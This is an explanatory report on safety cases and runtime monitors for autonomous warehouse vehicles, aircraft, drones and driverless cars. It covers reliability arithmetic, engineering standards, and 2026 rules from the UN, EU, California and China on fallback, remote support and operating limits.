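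Most of the evidence therefore has to concern the guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* keeps machine learning out of the guards in its example, since a learned guard might be impossible to verify. It also discusses whether a monitor is feasible, which requires an operating region that is safe, still useful, and easier to verify than the learned component. Designers could define such a region by requiring 0.95 metres of clear floor, but not by requiring that nobody intends to cross.

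*Implementation of Augmented Reality in Autonomous Warehouses* (2018) describes a site where the planner could not be certified, mainly because every component and software library would have needed its own certificate. The developers instead designed a certifiable safety vest for workers, and robots slow down within 8 to 10 metres of it. A safety case for that site would need evidence that people wear the vest.

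The collision rate still rises in proportion to the planner's failure rate, so engineers have to establish that failure rate again whenever they retrain the planner. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, or 37 days of driving by the whole fleet.

### Common causes and the million-hour claim

If the planner makes a dangerous error 10⁻⁴ times an hour and the safeguard fails once in 100 demands, independent failures would give a collision rate of

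10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ an hour

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's dangerous errors have a cause that also disables the safeguard, such as a power fault or a wrong speed reading. The safeguard fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest, so the rate is

10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

The fleet would then have almost two collisions a year. A safeguard ten times as reliable would lower the rate only to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, but reducing the shared causes from 5% to 1% would lower it to 2 × 10⁻⁶. To meet the top claim, the company could limit shared causes to 0.5% and safeguard failures to one in 250 demands.

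Demonstrating a collision rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour by testing alone, at 95% confidence, takes about 3 million hours without a collision, which is more than ten years of driving for this fleet. Testing the parts separately is much faster because, besides the 30,000 hours for the planner, the company needs only about 300 staged emergencies in which the safeguard never fails. This saving depends entirely on the safeguard failing independently of the planner. Showing through ordinary driving that the safeguard fails in fewer than 1% of real planner errors would require about 300 such errors, which at 10⁻⁴ per hour would also take 3 million hours.

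Hardware breakdowns may account for only a small part of the safeguard's failures. An Omron manual appears to give a rate of 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for the laser system that the company's mobile robots use to detect people. If such a failure went unnoticed until a yearly inspection, the scanner would be out of order in about one emergency in 540. The rest of the one-in-100 allowance has to cover cases where a working scanner misses a person or the brakes respond too weakly.

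Failures can also coincide even when the hardware is completely separate. A worker in dark clothing crouching behind a pallet is hard to detect with a camera or a laser, so if the planner misses that worker, the scanner is more likely to miss them too. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) presents a way around this problem for safeguards simple enough to have no design faults. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a software system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

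Engineers using this method estimate the probability that the safeguard contains a design fault, rather than how often it fails. A planner error when the worker crouches down does not change this probability, because any design fault was already in the scanner. If the probability is 1%, the collision rate is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ an hour, even if a faulty scanner would miss everyone. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to safeguards that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

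This 10⁻⁶ averages over two very different situations. There is a 99% chance that the scanners have no design fault, and a 1% chance that they have one and the fleet could have up to 29 collisions a year. All 50 scanners have the same design, so they would all have the fault.

Shared mechanisms such as sensors add a separate term to the rate. In an example of a two-channel shutdown system, Littlewood and Rushby assume a 10⁻⁵ chance per demand of a common-cause failure, a 10⁻³ chance that the complex channel fails and a 10⁻² chance that the simple one has a fault. The total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 × 10⁻⁵. They warn that assessors may find it hard to justify a common-cause figure below 10⁻⁵, which would limit the reliability anyone can claim. They are more optimistic about monitored systems, because designers can remove many of the shared mechanisms.

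Uncertainty about the figures also adds up. If engineers are 95% confident in the planner's failure rate and 90% confident in the scanner's probability of a fault, they can be only 85% confident in the product of the two.

### Choosing what the monitor checks

Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored properties directly from the safety case, because software can meet its specification while the whole machine is in danger. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were available to control fuel transfer. The one rated healthier was in control, but it could not send commands to the pumps.

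A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. The safeguard therefore depended on the condition of the equipment it was supposed to check. Monitoring how fuel was distributed between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight. The warehouse vehicle would have a similar flaw if it acted on the scanner's signal only when the planner reported a fault.

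A monitor can also work as designed and make an emergency worse. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty electronics. The aircraft was stalling and did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about nuisance triggers, with stronger evidence where a needless intervention could hurt someone.

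### Keeping the case valid in service

Once the vehicle is in service, the company can link each sub-claim to a measurement, called a safety performance indicator. Under one approach, any violation of the indicator refutes the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead raises or lowers confidence in the claim as evidence arrives. That requires more than a yes-or-no signal, which is all most runtime monitors provide, according to *CUBICS* (2026).

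The scanner makes the planner's errors easier to count because it records a stop each time it prevents a collision. At the planner's claimed error rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, the fleet should have about 2.4 such stops in a 30-day month. Eight or more would occur in only about one month in 300 at that rate, so if they did occur, the claimed rate would almost certainly be wrong. Before counting, reviewers would have to exclude stops caused by stray cartons and dust.

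The scanner cannot count the people it misses, so the company needs another way to count them, such as ceiling cameras or reports from workers. One missed person would refute the claim that the scanner detects everyone in its field, but would not disprove a failure rate of one in 100.

The case should also state in advance what happens when a claim fails, including any governed degradation. For example, the site manager might limit all 50 vehicles to 0.3 m/s, and only the safety engineer could restore full speed, after finding the cause. Engineers then have to decide which evidence to renew. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* mentions a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case affected by an update or repeated alerts and uses cost estimates to decide what to renew first.

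### Standards for vehicles, drones and machines

Standards differ in how much of this argument they leave to the manufacturer.

| Standard and edition | Subject | Monitors | Degraded modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (2023) | Safety cases for autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Argue that the system detects its faults and limits; track safety indicators in service | Argue that each mode and each change of mode is acceptably safe |
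| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics | Detect a fault and respond before it causes harm | Define the safe state, driver warnings and reduced functions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault | Find the conditions that cause them, and keep looking in service | Restrict the function where it performs too poorly |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of automated driving | Cover the whole driving system | Plan the fallback and the minimal risk condition |
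| SORA 2.5 | Risk of a drone operation | Keep the drone within its permitted volume | End the flight if it leaves |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems in general | Meet a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 | Define a safe state for each safety function |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Safety-related machine controls | Meet a performance level from a to e | Left to the machine's own standard |
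| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Use sufficiently reliable stop and speed functions | Reduced speed or a protective stop |
| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | Detect people and brake in time | Low speed where person detection is off |

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. One of its rules is well suited to runtime assurance. It lets designers assign an ASIL D requirement to a simple monitor and develop the planner under ordinary quality management, but only if the two are sufficiently independent. But a camera that works as specified and still misses a pedestrian in low sun has no fault under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers that hazard, so a car's safety case needs both standards.

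UL 4600 covers the safety argument as a whole, listing topics that a safety case must address without prescribing a design or setting a pass mark for road performance. Aurora, the driverless-truck company, has published a framework for this kind of case. Its top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads. The five claims below it are that the trucks are proficient in normal operation, fail-safe when faults occur, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy.

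Runtime assurance appears under both headings because it responds to faults, such as a dead sensor, and to unsafe behaviour that may involve no fault, such as a planner steering towards a worker. The safety case could miss a cause that leads to both unless someone examines the two parts of the argument together. Outsiders can use the published framework to check that the right topics are present, but they would need the underlying evidence to judge whether the trucks are safe.

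Under SORA, a drone operator starts with the operation rather than the aircraft, determining a ground risk class and an air risk class that together give an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone, its crew and its maintenance. The containment requirement also depends on who is next to the flight area. A drone over an empty field may need strong containment if a full stadium is nearby, and a geofence monitor can be a central part of that safety case. At the stricter levels, the operator must show that a single failure will not carry the drone beyond its ground risk buffer.

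Machine standards are more prescriptive. Under ISO 13849-1, performance level d permits between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures of a safety function per hour. This range covers only failures of the control equipment, so it excludes cases where a working scanner misses a worker's arm because it is above the scanning plane. For designs with redundant channels, the standard also requires at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of precautions against common-cause failures, such as separate wiring and different technologies. The checklist encourages good design, but its score does not measure how often two channels fail together.

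According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition of the truck standard requires performance level d for both person detection and brake control. The older European standard only required the detector to generate a signal that could stop the truck. The 2020 edition requires the truck to stop before contact, so assessors must test the brakes and the detector together. Where a truck has to approach a rack so closely that its detection is muted, its speed is limited to 0.3 m/s. The standard sets no performance level for steering.

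BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* (2023) lists the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 as current. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023* explains that, under this edition, the brakes must also engage if the truck loses power or control of its steering. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) excludes public roads, areas open to the public and remotely controlled trucks, so the company would need a different standard and new evidence if the example vehicle drove through a shop.

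The American standard R15.08 assigns separate duties to manufacturers, integrators and users, according to *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025). The warehouse case could divide duties the same way. The manufacturer can supply the brake tests, the integrator can set the scanner's field for the site, and the warehouse operator has to keep the floor dry.

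### Objections to safety cases

Engineers who write a safety case for their own machine may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. *Assurance 2.0* acknowledges this confirmation bias as a natural concern. Outside reviewers can help, but they usually arrive late in development. The paper's remedies include recording defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and writing a "countercase" arguing that the machine is unsafe.

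Some evidence suggests that looking for defeaters works. One of the 19 practitioners said their organization had written a safety case for each release of a product. When it first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but confirmation bias would lead people to miss problems like these. But the method has no clear stopping point, and practitioners can make a case look stronger by rewording ordinary claims as defeated doubts.

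Critics can also object that nobody can verify independence, and the arithmetic for the warehouse fleet largely supports them, since confirming it directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Engineers can still remove known shared causes and inject faults to look for others. They can also include a cautious common-cause term in the calculation. Setting that term to zero because nobody has found a shared cause yet would be misleading. If the top claim fails with the term included, they have to improve the design or make a weaker claim.

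A related problem is deciding how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the Assurance 2.0 method leaves practitioners to choose the threshold. A company under pressure to launch could choose a low one. Regulators or independent assessors could prevent this by agreeing on the threshold before they see the results.

Finally, a company may write the safety case after it has finished the design. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), the official review found that preparing the aircraft's safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The paper also describes the evidence that safety cases improve safety as inconclusive.

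Of the 19 practitioners, 12 mentioned compliance as a reason for preparing a safety case, making it one of the two most common reasons. Only six mentioned keeping a "live" case that changes with the system. One practitioner had begun a case only because a standard required it, but later came to consider the work much more important than that. A live case is a good reply to the objection if engineers can still change the machine in response to it. In the warehouse, the doubt about people stepping sideways should lead to a lower speed limit beside the racks before the vehicles enter service. If the company had already promised its customer full speed everywhere, the engineers would be under pressure to explain the doubt away.

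## What the law requires of fallback, remote support and operating limits

Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for automated road vehicles. The UN rules of June 2026 and California's rules of April 2026 both require them, but they differ on fallback, remote staff, reporting and operating limits.

| Rules | When the system cannot continue | What remote staff may do | What companies report | Who can restrict operation |
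|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Reach a mitigated risk condition, in a place the rules leave open | Mostly undefined | Safety-relevant occurrences, including failures to reach that condition | National authorities |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Stop in a minimal risk condition | Confirm a manoeuvre or request a slow move, but never drive | Safety data from service | Member states, for traffic and local transport services |
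| California, April 2026 | Reach a minimal risk condition or, failing that, a controlled stop | Assist, or drive with a permit | Crashes, immobilizations, system failures, miles and, in tests, hard braking | The state DMV; local emergency officials for temporary zones |

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts with the same technical requirements under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Most of that agreement's members approve a vehicle type before sale and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the US, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to UNECE's session report.

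Neither text governs cars on the road yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice giving countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported an expected wait of about a month. The global regulation takes effect only where a government writes it into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), predicts that the US will almost certainly not adopt it, although the text may still influence American regulators.

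The rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. One may hand the driving back to a person in the car, called the fallback user, while the other must manage every fallback itself. If a fallback user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*.

In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a clearer rule for handovers that come too late, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes UN vehicle-rule documents. If too little time remained for a safe transfer, the car would have to go to a mitigated risk condition by itself. During a transfer, it would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. Seven seconds is probably too short for a fully distracted driver, so a car that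 finds a closed lane 4 seconds ahead should not start a handover.

The UN's draft guidance describes a mitigated risk condition as a full stop with the parking brake on. The regulation does not prescribe how the car reaches that state or where it stops, so stopping in the lane can qualify, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. It also does not require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place, as SAE noted in April. In July the drafters added an example of a reportable failure, in which the car does not respond as its manufacturer's safety case describes. They removed their text about the chosen stopping place and deferred the question of stops that contribute to a later collision to the next phase of work.

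This could favor manufacturers that commit to less. Suppose one manufacturer's safety case commits its cars to reaching the shoulder, and they fail in 40 of 1,000 fallbacks. Another commits its cars only to stopping in the lane, and they always succeed. The first may have 40 failures to report and the second none, although the second's cars block lanes far more often. An approval authority can prevent this by rejecting the second safety case, but the rules set no minimum standard for where a car should stop.

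### Management, safety case and monitoring in service

According to UNECE's reports of the drafting sessions, the UN rules rely more on three connected duties than on pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures covering the product's whole life. It must write a safety case for the particular automated driving system. It must also monitor its vehicles in service, investigate problems, report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis.

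For example, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that its cars stop for flooded lanes. If a car drives into deep water, the monitoring process should detect the event, and the management system should specify who investigates, who changes the software and who revises the claim. Each car must also store safety-relevant data, so investigators do not have to rely on video edited by the company.

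The rules contain almost no numbers. Sidley cites the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" as typical. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and the draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Carmakers' associations welcomed this approach because it leaves room for new designs. But two authorities may accept very different evidence, and since members of the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority.

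Common indicators would make such differences easier to see. The European Commission tested several on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. This means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. This indicator would not detect a car that stops for no reason on an empty road.

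### The gap in the definition of remote support

The draft of Regulation No. 185 that went to the vote mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A proposal for the UNECE guidance explains that the drafters meant the same thing by "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", although the terms seem to describe different activities. Both mean that a person supports a decision, such as which lane to take, while the automated system keeps performing the whole driving task.

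In October the UK proposed dividing remote support into remote assistance, remote driving, remote termination (disabling an automated feature until someone lifts the order) and remote fleet management (observing vehicles without driving them).

The UK wants to agree on definitions first, without adding duties. New requirements might follow, including one for how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. That requirement would matter more than the definitions, because the problem in the San Francisco blackout was that remote assistants answered too late, not that anyone misunderstood their role.

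Drafters expect intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If Regulation No. 185 enters into force on schedule, it could apply for two years or more without rules on this point. The drafters' list of topics also includes driving systems that use a single neural network from camera to steering. Japan has warned that the cause of an accident is hard to trace in such systems.

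### The EU's narrower approval

The EU already has binding rules, but only for three uses: driving in a predefined area, driving on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. Manufacturers could initially register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. At that rate, a fleet as large as Waymo's in February 2026 would take two years to register. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment made unlimited numbers possible for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, but robotaxis remain under the cap. The amendment entered into force on 24 March, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

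The 2022 regulation accepts a temporary speed limit as part of a vehicle's safety strategy, alongside a full stop and remote intervention, so it allows degraded modes. A manufacturer applying for approval must also describe the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator. The authority can then ask how many vehicles could meet the same condition at once.

The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar services. This standard is probably lower than the UN's, which is based on a competent and careful driver, because ordinary traffic includes tired and drunk drivers. Approving a vehicle type doesn't settle where it may run, since member states keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services.

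### California's graded restrictions

California's DMV requires manufacturers to describe how the automated system reaches a minimal risk condition and how a driverless vehicle comes to a controlled stop if the system has failed too badly to do that. Pony.ai's test car lacked an effective fallback of the second kind when a false alarm shut down its driving system in 2021.

California permits remote driving, which the EU forbids. Remote drivers and remote assistants must both have training and a driving licence, but only remote drivers need a permit, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV first proposed permits for both. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can keep using assistants abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the California State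 Assembly found no such limit for remote robotaxi drivers.

During the San Francisco blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. The limit covers only the time to answer, so a company can meet it and still take twenty minutes to clear the lane.

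Local officials can also close an area electronically during an emergency. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A car travelling at 25 mph on a clear street covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, but in a traffic jam it may not move at all. If the emergency has disabled the mobile network, the order may never reach the car.

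The biggest change is in how the DMV can restrict a company. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV considered a complete ban too drastic and negotiated an agreement for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to stop the whole service or leave it unrestricted. A regulator with only those two options may wait too long to act, because stopping the service also ends the trips that cause no trouble.

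The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area, road types, hours, speed or the weather it drives in, or require a person in the vehicle. These limits have different effects. Suppose a fleet causes 1,000 lane blockages a month, 600 of them in rain, although it does only a tenth of its driving in rain. Halving the fleet would leave about 500 blockages and remove half the service. Banning it from driving in rain would leave 400 and remove a tenth of the service. But if the cause is a shortage of remote assistants, a smaller fleet is the better remedy because it also reduces surges in requests for help.

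To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data on how it has corrected the problem. This is governed degradation for a whole fleet, with a named authority and a condition for returning to full operation. The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026, for example, left the company's city service running. The triggers are less precise than in a well-designed machine because the DMV can act on any unreasonable risk, so companies cannot tell in advance how many blocked lanes will lead to a restriction.

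### What cities and companies object to

Cities have to deal with blocked streets but have little control over the fleets. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo's application for commercial service across the city. It cited emergency calls about cars that had obstructed lanes for minutes to hours, and argued that most of these stops went unreported because they happened late at night. The new immobilization reports partly address this complaint. However, local officials can close an area only temporarily, and the DMV still decides on lasting limits.

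Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules specify no penalty. A human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence. The city's complaint is fair here, because a notice affects a company only if the DMV chooses to act on it. But letting every city set its own fleet limits would also be a problem, because one robotaxi trip may cross several cities.

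Companies have a good argument against the required test mileage. Most must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before offering a commercial service, and heavy trucks must complete 500,000 at each stage. Sidley cites research that found it takes hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate safety. If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its developer can be 95% confident only that its injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The requirement can still keep out a car that fails every few thousand miles, but it proves little about injuries.

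Companies would also prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems if the manufacturer has a safety case. It is uncertain how much of its power to impose graded limits California would keep. A national safety case could cover braking or sensor faults well, but state officials are more likely to know which local roads flood. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and work zones, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

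### China's rule for lost connections

China's draft mandatory standard addresses the weakness that the Wuhan stoppage exposed. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle's onboard system must carry out a reasonable control strategy rather than leave the problem to remote staff. Drafters completed the version for official approval on 16 June 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The standard was still a draft in July. According to UNECE's session report, a Chinese delegate told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the global regulation with more detailed provisions.

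The requirement would rule out a design that needs a remote answer before it can do anything safe, but its effect depends on what counts as "reasonable". The cars in Wuhan reportedly stopped because the lost connection triggered their minimal-risk strategy, which is also a local response. If an assessor accepts a stop in the lane as reasonable, they might pass. A test that cuts the connection on a busy road and requires the car to reach a legal parking place would settle this.

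### Drones and industrial machines

Under Part 107, the ordinary US rules for small drones, the pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the aviation regulator, the FAA, grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace many individual waivers with standard permits and certificates for flights beyond visual line of sight. A flight coordinator would supervise largely automated flights and intervene when necessary, while an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Any final rule may differ from the proposal.

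The EU has had rules for such drone flights for several years. Most operators need an authorization based on a risk assessment such as SORA. For some simple flights over sparsely populated areas, they can instead declare that they follow a standard scenario, which limits the distance from the pilot to one kilometre, or two with observers watching the airspace. The drone must have a geofence and a separate means of ending the flight, which must force the drone down and stop it flying sideways under power. This second device must also be independent of both the autopilot and the geofence, a requirement of runtime assurance that few laws state so plainly.

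For industrial machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. A warehouse vehicle with a learned planner and a conventional safety scanner should not need this assessment, because its safety function is not learned. A neural network that detects people and stops a robot arm may need it. The requirement is less clear if the manufacturer trained the network beforehand and it no longer changes in use, since "self-evolving" could refer to the training or to later behaviour.

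A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show this data to the authorities for a year. A monitor that checks every command against a fixed boundary and logs each intervention is well suited to these duties.

Remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines may only stop or start a machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if the required supervisory function is inactive. China's draft rule for cars is nearly the opposite, because it requires cars to handle the failure of remote help by themselves. Both rules can be right, since stopping on the spot is usually safe in a warehouse but not on a fast road.
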